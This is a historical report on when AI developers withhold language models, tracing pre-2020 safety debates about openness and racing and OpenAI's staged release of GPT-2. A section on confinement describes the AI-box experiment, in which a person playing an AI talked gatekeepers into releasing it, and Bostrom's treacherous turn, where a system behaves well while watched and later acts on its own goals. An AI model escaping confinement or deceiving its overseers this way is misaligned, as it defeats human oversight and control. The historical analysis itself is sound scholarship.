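# Withholding Capable Language Models: What the AI Safety Community Expected Before 2020 and What Happened

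## What it means to withhold a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models, which their developers mostly offer to the public. Several times since 2019, though, a developer has kept a finished model from the public, or released it slowly, for fear of how people might use it. Before 2020, a fairly small number of researchers and forum writers had argued about when developers should do this, which developers would, and how others would react. Release decisions from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to the models developers withheld in 2026 let us check their expectations.

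In this report, withholding a language model means a developer's choice not to release the model, its weights or the research behind it to the public. A developer can withhold some of these while releasing others.

### The parts of a release

GPT-2 illustrates how a language model is made. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced it. At each step of training, software compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, so that the prediction would have been slightly better. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights. To generate text with the finished model, a user supplies an opening, the model predicts the next word, the software adds that word to the text, and the cycle repeats.

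Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, that a model first picks up syntax and then has to learn something about how the world works to get better at prediction. GPT-2 could answer questions and summarise articles, though not very well, without being trained for either task. This matters for decisions about release because developers do not build in a model's abilities one at a time, and they find out what it can do partly by trying it after training.

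A developer with a finished model can publish or withhold at least five things: the paper, the training code, the data, the weights, and use of the running model. The paper gives other specialists the method and results. If they also have the code and data, they can repeat the training, provided they can pay for the computing, which can take many weeks for large models. Releasing the weights spares them that expense. The weights come as a file containing a very long list of numbers, with some code that defines the model's structure. Anyone who has the file can run the model, train it further on other material, or remove its safety features without being monitored, and the developer cannot take the file back. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests through a web page or an API, which lets other people's software send text to the model. The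 developer can then see what users ask for, refuse some requests, and close accounts.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these choices in six steps, from fully closed, where outsiders may not know the model exists, to fully open, where they can download everything, including the data. Solaiman also groups the parts of a release by whether outsiders would want them to use the model, study its risks or rebuild it, and finds that the groups overlap. For example, rebuilding the same model requires its full training data, which auditors also want, so a developer that withholds the data to prevent copying also prevents much of the auditing.

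OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, but published a description of the model and gradually let more people use it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), published in May, gave the model's size (175 billion weights, ten times more than any earlier model of its type) and reported that human judges had difficulty telling its news articles from real ones. In June 2020, OpenAI opened a hosted service to a limited group of approved users (OpenAI, 2020). In November 2021, it dropped the waiting list, so developers in any supported country could sign up and start using the model (OpenAI, 2021), but it still kept the weights to itself. Whether GPT-3 counts as a withheld model therefore depends on whether one means the weights, the description or access to the model.

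Publishing a component of a model, such as its weights, does not mean that everyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta lets people download, takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 without the servers to house them. A closed model with a chat page requires no such hardware and little technical skill, so more people can use it, including malicious users with few technical skills. Open weights give users more control over a model than a chat page does, but often fewer people are able to run it.

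### The custom of open publication

In the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers routinely posted their papers online for free. Sutton and Gong (2017) checked the papers of 63 selective computer-science conferences against arXiv, a free online archive, and found more than 60% of the machine-learning papers from 2017 there. Across all of computer science the share was 23%, up from 1% ten years earlier. At ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, 48% of the papers were online before reviewers accepted them.

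Researchers also defended the habit when the publisher of *Nature* announced a machine-learning journal that would charge its readers. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reported that between a Saturday evening and the following Tuesday morning, 2,160 people signed a pledge not to write, review or edit for it.

Researchers published code less consistently than papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) found that fewer than half the papers at the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, another leading conference, came with code. The share rose to 74.4% in 2019, after the organisers asked authors for code but did not require it. Researchers often released model weights too. In November 2018 Google published BERT, then among the best language models, with its paper, its code and several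 trained versions. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) said that anyone could now train a first-rate question-answering system in about half an hour on one of Google's cloud processors, or in a few hours on a single graphics chip.

Researchers shared their work for scientific reasons. Shevlane compared their view of code to a biologist's view of a lab notebook. Where training was too expensive for others to repeat, colleagues expected researchers to share the model itself so that they could verify the results. Researchers did not share everything, and Google and Facebook, for example, kept some of their training datasets private. Researchers also had no settled practice for weighing what a stranger might do with a published model. Shevlane wrote that AI systems left the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people treated them as knowledge when they were also working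 machines.

It was news when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published only a much smaller version, citing concerns about malicious use. Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, called this the first time an AI laboratory had refused to open its work in the name of safety. Companies had previously kept work private for commercial reasons or to protect personal data, and OpenAI had a strong record of openness.

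### Two worries

The reason was new to most machine-learning researchers but more familiar to the safety community, meaning the researchers, institutes and forum writers who worried before 2020 about catastrophe from advanced AI. The community included staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and OpenAI itself. Its members had no common programme, and they wrote repeatedly about two rather different worries.

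One danger was that people would use AI for fraud, propaganda, surveillance or attacks. The other was that nobody would be in control of it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that systems more capable than humans could threaten humanity's existence, for instance by seizing power. Developers might make this more likely by racing one another. In its 2018 Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI worried that the last stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

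In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published three days before the GPT-2 announcement, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts tended to sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accident. They proposed structure as a third category, for harms that can occur without anyone misusing AI or any system malfunctioning, such as a weakening of nuclear deterrence. A careless race to develop AI fits this category better than either of the other two.

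The two worries lead to different decisions about what to withhold. Someone afraid of misuse will want to keep the weights from strangers, but may see little harm in publishing a paper. Someone afraid of a race has more reason to worry about the paper, since a good idea speeds up every laboratory that reads it, even if the model it describes is harmless. A developer that keeps a powerful model from the public while using it internally has dealt with misuse by outsiders but has done very little about loss of control. OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for holding back GPT-2. Much of the earlier thinking had been about the other worry, and people on both sides of the 2019 argument did not always notice the difference.

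### Forecasts, recommendations and commitments

Statements about withholding also come in three kinds, which writers often mixed: forecasts, recommendations and commitments. A forecast describes what will happen. A recommendation is advice about what somebody should do, which may be wise or foolish and may be followed or ignored but, unlike a forecast, can't be proved false by events. A commitment is a promise that its maker keeps, breaks or withdraws.

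OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement contains a forecast, a recommendation and a commitment. OpenAI quoted the forecast from its Charter, which says "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It recommended that governments do more to monitor the spread and effects of AI. It also committed to discussing its release strategy publicly again in six months, which it did that August. The forecast would have been wrong if OpenAI had kept publishing everything, but governments could have ignored the recommendation without making OpenAI wrong.

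Some statements are hard to score even after they are sorted. The Charter forecasts that OpenAI will publish less, but gives no date or amount, so nearly any drop would satisfy it. It also says that if a careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody can say whether OpenAI has kept this promise until OpenAI or someone else judges that the condition holds.

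### Five assumptions

The advice to withhold a dangerous model made sense only if five beliefs behind it were at least roughly true.

1. Developers can tell when a model is dangerous. They also have to do so before release, with whatever evidence they have by then. OpenAI admitted in the GPT-2 announcement that it was not sure its decision was right, and it allowed for harmful uses that it could not yet anticipate. Five years later OpenAI (2024) told the US government that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Part of the trouble is circular, because the best evidence about misuse comes from people using the model, and withholding cuts that evidence off.

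2. Rivals will not soon release the same thing. If they do, the developer has given up the benefits of release and prevented little. OpenAI knew that others could reproduce GPT-2. It argued only that its strategy would limit how many could do so at first, and would give the field time to talk. Precedent was not encouraging: Pineau and colleagues noted that other groups had reproduced BERT and the Go-playing program AlphaGo within months of their release, if not weeks. How long a delay has to be depends on the worry behind it. A few months may be enough for an email provider to improve its filters. In a race towards AGI the same few months are worth little unless somebody spends them on safety.

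3. Restricted access is workable. A developer that keeps its weights usually still wants some outsiders to use the model, such as safety researchers or paying customers, and so it has to choose them, watch them and stop the file from leaking. Solaiman considered restricted downloads unreliable, since researchers share things with colleagues. She also described what happened to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer first offered only as a hosted service: the weights leaked within 12 days. Hosting alone does not settle the matter, because users can attack some models through queries, and somebody has to monitor what they send.

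4. The feared misuse would otherwise occur. OpenAI's list for GPT-2 included misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and phishing. For withholding to prevent any of these, somebody must want to do them, must find the model better or cheaper than the means already to hand, and must lack a substitute. The harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow is its marginal risk. Zhang thought GPT-2's was small. None of the published samples seemed to him good enough for direct misuse, and he expected people to grow sceptical of machine-written text as they had of retouched photographs. The assumption is awkward to test. If nobody misuses a withheld model, either the precaution worked or there was no danger in the first place, and the most capable abusers take care that nobody sees them. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts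 of Language Models*, conceded this last point about state-backed groups.

5. The public and other researchers will accept the decision. No law required anyone to withhold a language model in 2019, and a single laboratory, as Shevlane points out, cannot make important changes to a field's sharing practices by acting alone. It needs other laboratories to hold back similar models, and it needs critics not to rebuild the model to make a point. Opinion divided at once. Zhang feared that others would copy OpenAI and end the open culture that had made the field productive, while another essay in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision. The assumption also connects one release to the next, since a laboratory that raises the alarm over a model which then proves harmless will have a harder time persuading anyone when it has a dangerous one.

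## Advice before 2019 to publish less as AI grew more capable

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019, the safety community had been arguing about openness for a little over three years, since OpenAI's founding. As late as 2016, Nick Bostrom knew of no academic work on whether AI developers should publish freely. Most of those who took up the question concluded that laboratories should publish less as AI became more powerful. They were concerned mainly about a race between developers, and much less about fraud or propaganda by outsiders. Hardly any of them said when a laboratory should stop publishing.

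### The race argument

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would spread AI as widely as possible. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". He and Musk expected that many AIs, used by many people, would keep any one bad actor in check.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied six days later in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He worried less about someone evil controlling a superintelligent system than about nobody being able to control it. He imagined two researchers, Dr Good and Dr Amoral. Dr Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape human control, so he will test his for as long as it takes, while Dr Amoral only wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr Amoral would win any race in which they started level. Alexander had hoped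 that the best researchers would join Dr Good and give him a head start. Open publication removes that head start, because Dr Amoral can download the plans Dr Good publishes and switch the system on while Dr Good is still making sure it is safe.

As Alexander himself said, this argument holds only if progress is abrupt and control is hard. He called a sudden jump from modest systems to world-changing ones a "hard takeoff". In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. If AI improved slowly instead, there would be many roughly equal systems that people could correct as they went along. It would then be right to worry about who controlled them, and he granted that OpenAI's plan made most sense in that case.

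His evidence that progress would be abrupt came largely from evolution. Going from cows to hominids with spears took 20 million years, but going from spears to nuclear weapons took only some tens of thousands. Researchers who had built an AI as intelligent as a cow might therefore need little more than extra simulated neurons to get much further. They would have very little time between the first useful AI and a superhuman one, and tests on the weaker system would be a poor guide to the stronger one.

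Alexander's advice was that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should". He set no condition for when this should begin, so it applied from the start. He also predicted that if developers published powerful designs, the most careless person in the world would be the first to use them to the full.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard disagreed. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing, and he wanted public opinion to turn against big secret projects. If he was right about the computing, Dr Amoral would need a supercomputer as well as the plans, and Alexander's story gives him one. The forum post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* sided with Alexander. It argued that OpenAI had made DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, more dangerous by becoming a credible rival to it, and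 that OpenAI's published results would help other groups that might care less about safety.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

OpenAI's founders privately planned for exceptions to openness before they announced the laboratory. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a forum user's compilation, includes a June 2015 email in which Altman suggested an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. He wanted the researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule.

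According to a court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay on 2 January 2016, warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders and its leading scientist, answered within the hour. He summarised the essay, added that the unscrupulous developer would need an overwhelming amount of hardware, and accepted the essay's conclusion. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

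Sutskever had also written, in parentheses, that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in a post about Musk's lawsuit to show that Musk had known the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI, but the quotation in its main text ends before the remark about recruitment. That remark makes OpenAI's early openness look less like a considered view about safety and more like a way for a new laboratory to attract researchers, who liked to publish.

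Sutskever's sentence is closer to a plan than a forecast. Its trigger is nearness to AGI, which he gave no way of measuring. Greg Brockman, another founder, used a different trigger that March when he drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*. He wrote that the best approach for the time being was to give research away, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". A model can be dangerous to share while being nowhere near AGI, and GPT-2 was the first model that OpenAI thought might be dangerous in this way.

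### Bostrom's weighing of openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) examined the problem far more carefully than anyone had before. The paper was public by early May 2016, when O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) linked to it, and the journal *Global Policy* published it a year later. Bostrom thanked Hassabis, among others, for comments.

He first distinguished several kinds of openness, because they have different consequences. A laboratory can be open about its source code, its scientific ideas, its data, its safety techniques, its capabilities (what its systems can do, and what it expects them to do next), or its goals and governance. He used "openness" on its own to mean releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. His list includes neither trained weights nor hosted access.

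Openness seemed good to him in the short term. People can copy software and ideas at almost no cost, so publishing them lets more people use existing techniques. The effect would be small, since so much was already public. Over a longer period, a general rule of openness might reduce investment, because a company that cannot profit from an idea has less reason to pay for it. A single open laboratory would reduce investment less, and would probably speed progress a little. Faster progress seemed desirable for the economy and for benefits such as safer cars, at a time when 1.2 million people died on the roads each year. He saw dangers in particular uses, such as cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. But basic AI research is general, so a laboratory can seldom publish an algorithm while withholding its dangerous uses.

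For the long term, Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever has such an AI to use it for the common good. He thought openness would have only a modest effect on the speed of progress, so he put most weight on what it would do to the race:

1. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data still separate them. More developers can then work near the frontier, and the leader's margin shrinks.
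2. Some safety work may be possible only once the rest of the system exists. Bostrom supposed that it takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, while a developer with one month's lead has to skip it or be overtaken.
3. Safety may also cost performance. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of its rivals can afford to use it.
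4. The more competitors there are, the likelier it is that at least one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

A developer can do safety work without losing its lead only if the lead is longer than the time the work takes. Openness shortens the lead but does little to change how long the work takes. This is true even if no developer is malicious, but a lead doesn't improve safety if the developer spends the extra months on a more capable system.

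Bostrom weighed this against the danger of concentrated power, which was Musk's reason for founding OpenAI. He agreed that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, but it was less clear whom openness would favour instead. Open algorithms give the advantage to governments and companies that can already buy the most computers if hardware is the scarce resource, but they help small groups if ideas are scarce, as a simple model in one of his footnotes can illustrate.

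Suppose building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate r per year. In y years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and a group of n researchers finds it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). Their chances of finding all k ideas are p^k and q^k, so the group's advantage is (q/p)^k. If ry = 0.1 and the group has ten researchers, it is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher when one idea is missing, and about 290 times as likely when three are. Publication gives everyone some of the missing ideas, and a small team's chances improve greatly when only one is left to find.

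Rivals gain less from reading a paper if progress depends more on hardware than on ideas. Bostrom could not tell which would be the bottleneck, and OpenAI was not sure either. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that they lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that big computer clusters mattered less. By July 2017, in emails that OpenAI later published, he expected to have to increase hardware spending exponentially every year.

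Bostrom also doubted Altman and Musk's hope that many AIs would restrain one another. Systems built from the same published code might all have the same flaw. A world with many independent AI powers might also be unable to coordinate, which could be fatal if some future technology made attack much easier than defence.

His overall judgement depended on whose interests count. If the main aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction, openness about code and science in the final stages looked harmful on balance, even after allowing for the risk of concentrated power. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has more reason to favour openness, because nearly 1% of them die each year and even a slightly earlier AI could matter a great deal to them. On either view, he counted help from outsiders as a reason for openness, since developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than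 about capability.

He therefore gave different advice for different kinds of openness. Developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals and plans. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might intensify the race. A project might start by sharing its code and science and close "at the appropriate time", because anything it published early would have spread by the final stage anyway. But he noted that a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised anyone a share of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to be open.

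Bostrom called his conclusions tentative and did not say how to recognise the appropriate time. He forecast what openness would cause but did not predict that laboratories would become less open. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people both within and outside the AI safety community disagreed about openness, and thought many people's fear of concentrated power was justified.

### From closing later to closing by default

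Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, did not want to wait for the appropriate time. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued that no clear signal would show people AGI was near. The same year he drafted a description of what an AGI project would need to be safe, but it was not published until 30 May 2022, as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky 2022). Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that staff had wanted to release it for years but never produced a revision they liked, so they finally published the draft almost unchanged. It is evidence of what Yudkowsky thought in 2017, but it can't have shaped the public argument over GPT-2.

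The strategy summary that MIRI shared in 2017 contained a shorter version of the idea. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good future to the conditions that future would require. One of these was a technological lead for a project with strong security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and "research closure", the ability to keep its findings inside the project. The lead had to be large enough for the project to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions. It treated secrecy as a permanent feature of a competent project, so there was no trigger for it. The claim combines a recommendation with a forecast that if things go well, a project like this will probably be the reason.

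OpenAI took a milder position in its Charter of April 2018, two months after researchers from several institutions had asked the field to reconsider its openness in the *Malicious Use* report. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it expected to publish less in the future. It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important, which is close to Bostrom's advice to treat the kinds of openness differently. The Charter passage is the clearest forecast in this group of texts, although OpenAI was predicting its own conduct and could make the forecast come true.

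MIRI went furthest when, in November 2018, it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected benefit to safety. It had been cautious for some time. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that staff had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was harmless before releasing it, even though it was an abstract theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, with no practical engineering.

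Nate Soares, who wrote much of the announcement, gave the risk of speeding up dangerous AI as one reason to publish less. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how anyone could aim a powerful AI at a chosen task, and he could not tell where this work would lead. It might resemble interval arithmetic, a method of calculating with guaranteed error bounds, which does not make computers faster. In that case MIRI should publish widely. But it might resemble probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to discovering the methods that can. Publishing might then help others build the systems MIRI feared sooner.

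Soares's other reasons mainly concerned research productivity. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished ideas. He expected substantial drawbacks, including trouble with hiring and fundraising and less feedback from other scientists, but thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

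Sutskever saw the approach of AGI as a reason to publish less. Soares thought that his worry about spillover mattered less if AGI was near, because MIRI's ideas would not have time to influence how other people built it. Sutskever was talking about methods that might soon work, and Soares about theory that might be useful in a decade. Even so, not everyone in the safety community agreed that researchers should publish less as AGI got closer. MIRI's commitment also concerned its own ideas, and it had no large model to release or withhold.

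### Confinement before contact with the world

Much of this advice reflected an older expectation that developers would first keep a superintelligence on a computer with no outside connection and study it there. Many people who thought about superintelligence shared this expectation, but they disagreed about whether the isolation would work.

In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to test whether a person could refuse to release an AI, using what he called the AI-box experiment. He played an AI that could communicate only through a text chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, was confident that no argument could persuade them to release such an AI, and had to keep talking for at least two hours. The first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more rounds for money, winning one and losing two. He kept the transcripts secret, so nobody can check what persuaded the gatekeepers. Five games with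 volunteers prove little about real laboratories, but they did undermine the confident claim that a person could simply refuse.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated confinement as one of several safety methods. A developer could isolate the system physically, limit the information going in and out, and set tripwires that shut it down if it tried something forbidden. It could also build an "oracle" that only answers questions. He considered such measures useful for a time but inadequate by themselves. A system with its own goals might behave well while it was weak and watched, then act on those goals once it was strong enough, which he called the treacherous turn. Its good behaviour in confinement would therefore be weak evidence that it was safe.

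Alexander's Dr Good, who spends years testing before he runs a full system, and Bostrom's six months of safety work both fit this picture. It is mostly an assumption about what a careful developer would do, not a forecast that developers would be careful. People who held it thought a race was dangerous largely because it would tempt developers to cut testing short. A system in a box has no customers, so they hardly discussed which outsiders should have access.

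### Those who expected gradual progress

Other members of the safety community expected a great many customers. The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in 2008 that progress would be gradual. Ten years later the leading advocate of that view was Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI. He set it out in the essay *Takeoff Speeds*, published on 24 February 2018, and in a companion forum post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*. In the post he said that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him and that he did not feel he really understood their view.

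He made a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it doubled over any one-year period. "Slow" is relative here, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one year. He believed that AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner if takeoff was slow, because weaker systems would be doing valuable work before anyone built the strongest ones.

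His main argument was about incentives. Developers always try to make AI as useful as they can, trading speed against generality and cost. The best available combination of these should improve in steps, and a merely very powerful AI should arrive before an incredibly powerful one, probably by some years. He also answered the argument from evolution, which Alexander had relied on. Evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so the leap from chimpanzees to humans partly reflects a change in what evolution was selecting for, whereas AI developers have been aiming at usefulness all along.

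People who expected a discontinuity replied that one missing insight might make everything else work at once, or that a secretive group might get far ahead unnoticed. Christiano said he would probably change his mind considerably if new algorithms had often made some economically important task a hundred times faster in a single step, but he knew of no such case. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute.

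This disagreement affects which decisions about withholding matter. If AI arrives abruptly, the world before it looks much like 2018, and the main decisions are which research to publish beforehand and what to do with a single extraordinary system. If it arrives gradually, developers will make a long series of release decisions and can learn from each before making the next. Christiano expected gradual progress to give researchers time to experiment with safety and policymakers time to respond. But he also thought it would take only a few years, and that people could still fail if they had not prepared.

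In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute questioned the idea of a single extraordinary system. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagined it as a mind pursuing goals, and proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and at the tasks those systems perform. Research and development itself consists of tasks that AI can increasingly automate. If this automation continues far enough, it leads to what he called comprehensive AI services, a large set of systems that together can do any task, including developing new services, without one general agent in charge.

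In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, Drexler (2019) called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", meaning that it contains a forecast as well as advice about what to build. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several discussions of the model with Drexler, treats the ideas as important but is sceptical of many of the conclusions.

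Drexler described AI as services for people to use, and the economic growth Christiano expected requires someone to sell AI to large numbers of people. On their view of the future, it would have been odd to expect complete secrecy from most developers, though neither was proposing rules for publication.

### Language models before GPT-2

None of these writers discussed language models as something a developer might have to withhold. Alexander's examples were chess computers and Google Maps. Bostrom mentioned sentiment analysis, software that judges the mood of a text, as a possible tool for oppressive governments, but he singled out the general research areas of deep learning and reinforcement learning. Soares wrote about image classifiers and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The Charter is about AGI and names no specific type of system.

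Drexler used machine translation as an example of a system that needs broad knowledge of the world but can safely be limited to one task. In February 2016, Sutskever described language as an unsolved problem: "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now." Three years later, OpenAI had to apply advice about racing towards AGI to a program that wrote plausible news stories.

### Expectations that events can check

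The table keeps forecasts apart from commitments and recommendations. Words in quotation marks are the authors' own, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Author | Date | Wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | A careful developer would isolate a very capable system and study it before letting it act in the world | Assumption |
| Altman, quoted by Alexander | December 2015 | "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone" | Commitment |
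| Alexander | December 2015 | If developers publish powerful designs, the most careless person "will always be the first one" to exploit them fully | Conditional forecast |
| Sutskever | January 2016 | As OpenAI gets closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open" | Plan |
| Sutskever | February 2016 | Massive clusters help, but "play a less important role" than ideas from top people | Forecast, by implication |
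| Hibbard | March 2016 | The first human-level AI will require computing on a large scale | Forecast |
| Bostrom | 2016 | Open development will produce "a larger number of actors" with AI near the state of the art | Conditional forecast |
| Bostrom | 2016 | Among enough competitors, "at least one team" will proceed without adequate safeguards | Conditional forecast |
| MIRI, quoted under Yudkowsky's post | 2017 | Developers will be unable to make most kinds of AGI safe afterwards "without long, multi-year delays" | Forecast |
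| Christiano | February 2018 | The economy will double "over some 4 year interval before it doubles over any 1 year interval" | Forecast |
| Christiano | February 2018 | Before powerful AGI, weaker systems "will already have radically transformed the world" | Forecast |
| OpenAI | April 2018 | Safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" | Forecast |
| MIRI | November 2018 | Most results "will remain internal-only" unless staff explicitly decide to release them | Commitment |
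| MIRI | November 2018 | The policy will cause "a significant net speed-up to our research progress" | Forecast |
| Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence* | January 2019 | AI will enable "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks" | Forecast |

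## How OpenAI held back and then released GPT-2

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes. The smallest came out on 14 February 2019 and the largest on 5 November, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI decided only in May to release the models in stages, and it explained many of its reasons only in August and November.

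### The February decision

OpenAI's stated reason, misuse, had become a topic in AI safety only a few years earlier. The first use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane could find is in a 2016 Quora answer by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow. Goodfellow thought too much of the discussion was about AI systems pursuing goals nobody had intended. He expected people to build AI to serve their own conflicting goals, so some systems would do harm because somebody wanted them to. The 2018 *Malicious Use* report, which OpenAI staff helped write, made the worry more concrete and stressed how easily new systems spread from an open research field.

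Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later explained in *Import AI 375* why GPT-2 seemed to warrant action (Clark, 2024). He recalled that staff had begun researching what people now call scaling laws, the regular way models improve as developers make them larger. They had trained GPT-2 in several sizes and seen its abilities grow with size, so they were already thinking about its successors. The largest version also set records on seven of eight tests, although OpenAI had not tuned it for any of them.

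OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger models' weights, the dataset and the training code. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI also let a few news outlets try a demonstration version.

OpenAI had little evidence for the four misuses it named: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample. On subjects that its training text covered heavily, such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The closest OpenAI came to demonstrating misuse was a version it had trained further on Amazon reviews, which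 could write reviews for a chosen star rating and product type. Clark wrote in 2024 that OpenAI should have done more experiments. It had run none to support the claim about impersonation, for example, and he thought this made the warning harder to trust.

In the announcement, OpenAI also described GPT-2 as a possible early case of the concerns forecast in its Charter. It expected that these concerns "may grow over time", a prediction as hard to disprove as the Charter's own. OpenAI knew that some researchers had "the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results", but hoped that holding the model back would give the AI community "more time to have a discussion" like those that researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had been having for years. It did not say how much time the community needed or what it should settle.

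None of this did much to address a race between developers, since any rival could read the paper. OpenAI thought the innovations behind GPT-2 were so basic to AI research that nobody could control work on them "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole".

### Why sources give different sizes

Older sources list the two smallest GPT-2 models at 117 million and 345 million weights, while newer ones list the same models at 124 million and 355 million. OpenAI explained in the notes to its published code that its original counts "were wrong due to an error". OpenAI still used the old figures in its May announcement, including 762 million for the third model, but had corrected them by August.

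Anyone can check the corrected figure for the smallest model by calculating the number of weights from its dimensions. *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator, gives 124,439,808. About 57 million of these are in layers that process each position in the text separately, 39 million in a table that represents words and word fragments as numbers, and 28 million in the parts that relate each word to the ones before it. Most of the rest are in a smaller table that encodes word order.

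| 2019 | Weights, as first given | Weights, corrected | Share of the full model | Published at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release, template for a legal agreement |
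| November | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million | 100% | Better detector, updated report |

OpenAI did not include the full training dataset in any of the four releases.

### A new plan in May

In February, OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but it did not promise to release anything more. Shevlane thinks the arrangement at first looked like a "partial release". After only about three months, OpenAI announced a staged release, in which it would publish the family of models gradually and study the effects of each before releasing the next. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revised stance.

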